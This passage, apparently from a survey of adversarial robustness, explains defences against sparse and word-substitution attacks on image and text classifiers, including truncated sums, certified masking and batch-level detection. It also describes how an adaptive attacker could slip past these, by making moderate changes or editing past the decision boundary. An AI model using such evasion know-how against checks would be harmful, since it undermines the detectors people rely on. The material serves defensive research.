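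The list is also the weak point because, as Zeng and colleagues argue, defenders can't know which substitutes an attacker will use. TextFooler selects from up to 50 per word, BERT-Attack generates new ones for each sentence, and synonym lists don't include misspellings. Any of these takes the text outside the guarantee. Masking avoids this problem because its guarantee covers any replacement, but that includes replacements that reverse the meaning.

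### Dropping the extreme terms

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) uses truncation, which takes far less computation than voting. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies the inputs by weights and adds up the products. Truncation drops the k largest and k smallest products before adding the rest.

Say the products are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Their sum is 4, and with k = 1 the truncated sum is 3. If an attacker changes one of the 1s to 100, the ordinary sum rises to 103, but the truncated sum rises only to 5, because the 100 is dropped and the 3, which was dropped before, is now counted. The size of the untouched products limits the damage, however extreme the new value is.

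Beliaev and colleagues prove that when two classes have bell-curve noise around their averages and the number of inputs is large, truncation with well-chosen weights tolerates nearly as many changes as the best possible classifier. For real networks, they combine truncation with adversarial training, using Sparse-RS as the attack. They report that adversarial training alone fails against sparse attacks, but the later results for the TRADES variant suggest it can work, at least when pixels must stay within their normal range.

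They also report that random deletion loses its robustness when changed pixels can take values of any size. This can only be true of changes beyond those the certificate covers, because a copy with every changed pixel deleted is the same whatever values those pixels had.

An attacker who knows about truncation can avoid extreme values and make moderate changes that truncation doesn't remove. These changes still shift the sum, and the attacker can look for the pixels where they shift it most. Adversarial training on the truncated network is meant to counter these attacks.

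Beliaev and colleagues name language as an application but test only images, and the made-up sentiment models show a difficulty with applying truncation to text. In "The film is funny", the second model's weights are 0, −0.1, 0 and 1.0. Dropping the largest and smallest leaves a total of 0, because it removes "funny", the word that decided the verdict. Truncation works when the evidence is spread over many inputs, as it is in most pictures and in long news articles, but often not in a single sentence.

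### Spotting altered inputs

A detector flags altered inputs without having to classify them correctly. Many detectors are classifiers trained on examples of known attacks, and they do worse on attacks that weren't in their training data.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whole batches of queries instead. They compare each batch with a set of unaltered images, using the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Their measures include how widely the features spread and how they respond to a little random noise. To decide whether a difference is more than chance, they mix the two groups, redivide them at random many times, and count how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one. This keeps the rate of false alarms at a chosen level without any knowledge of the attack.

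An older measure caught 91 percent of batches of 100 adversarial images but only 59 percent of batches of 20. The new method caught nearly all batches of ten when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a 255-step scale. It also worked against an attack that Zhou and colleagues designed to evade it. But the test can't detect a single altered image, and harmless changes, such as a switch to a different kind of photograph, can trigger it. The attacks were also all dense, meaning they could change every pixel.

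Text detectors rely on a similar fragility. The detector of Mosca and colleagues hides one word at a time and measures how the classifier's margin changes, and Zeng and colleagues found that masking a few words often restores the right label of an adversarial text. This may be partly because many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the input close to the decision boundary. An attacker who knows this can keep editing until the wrong label is secure. In a photograph, that may take a few dozen more pixels, which barely change what it shows, but each extra edit to a short text risks changing its meaning. A text detector may therefore help even when the attacker adapts to it.
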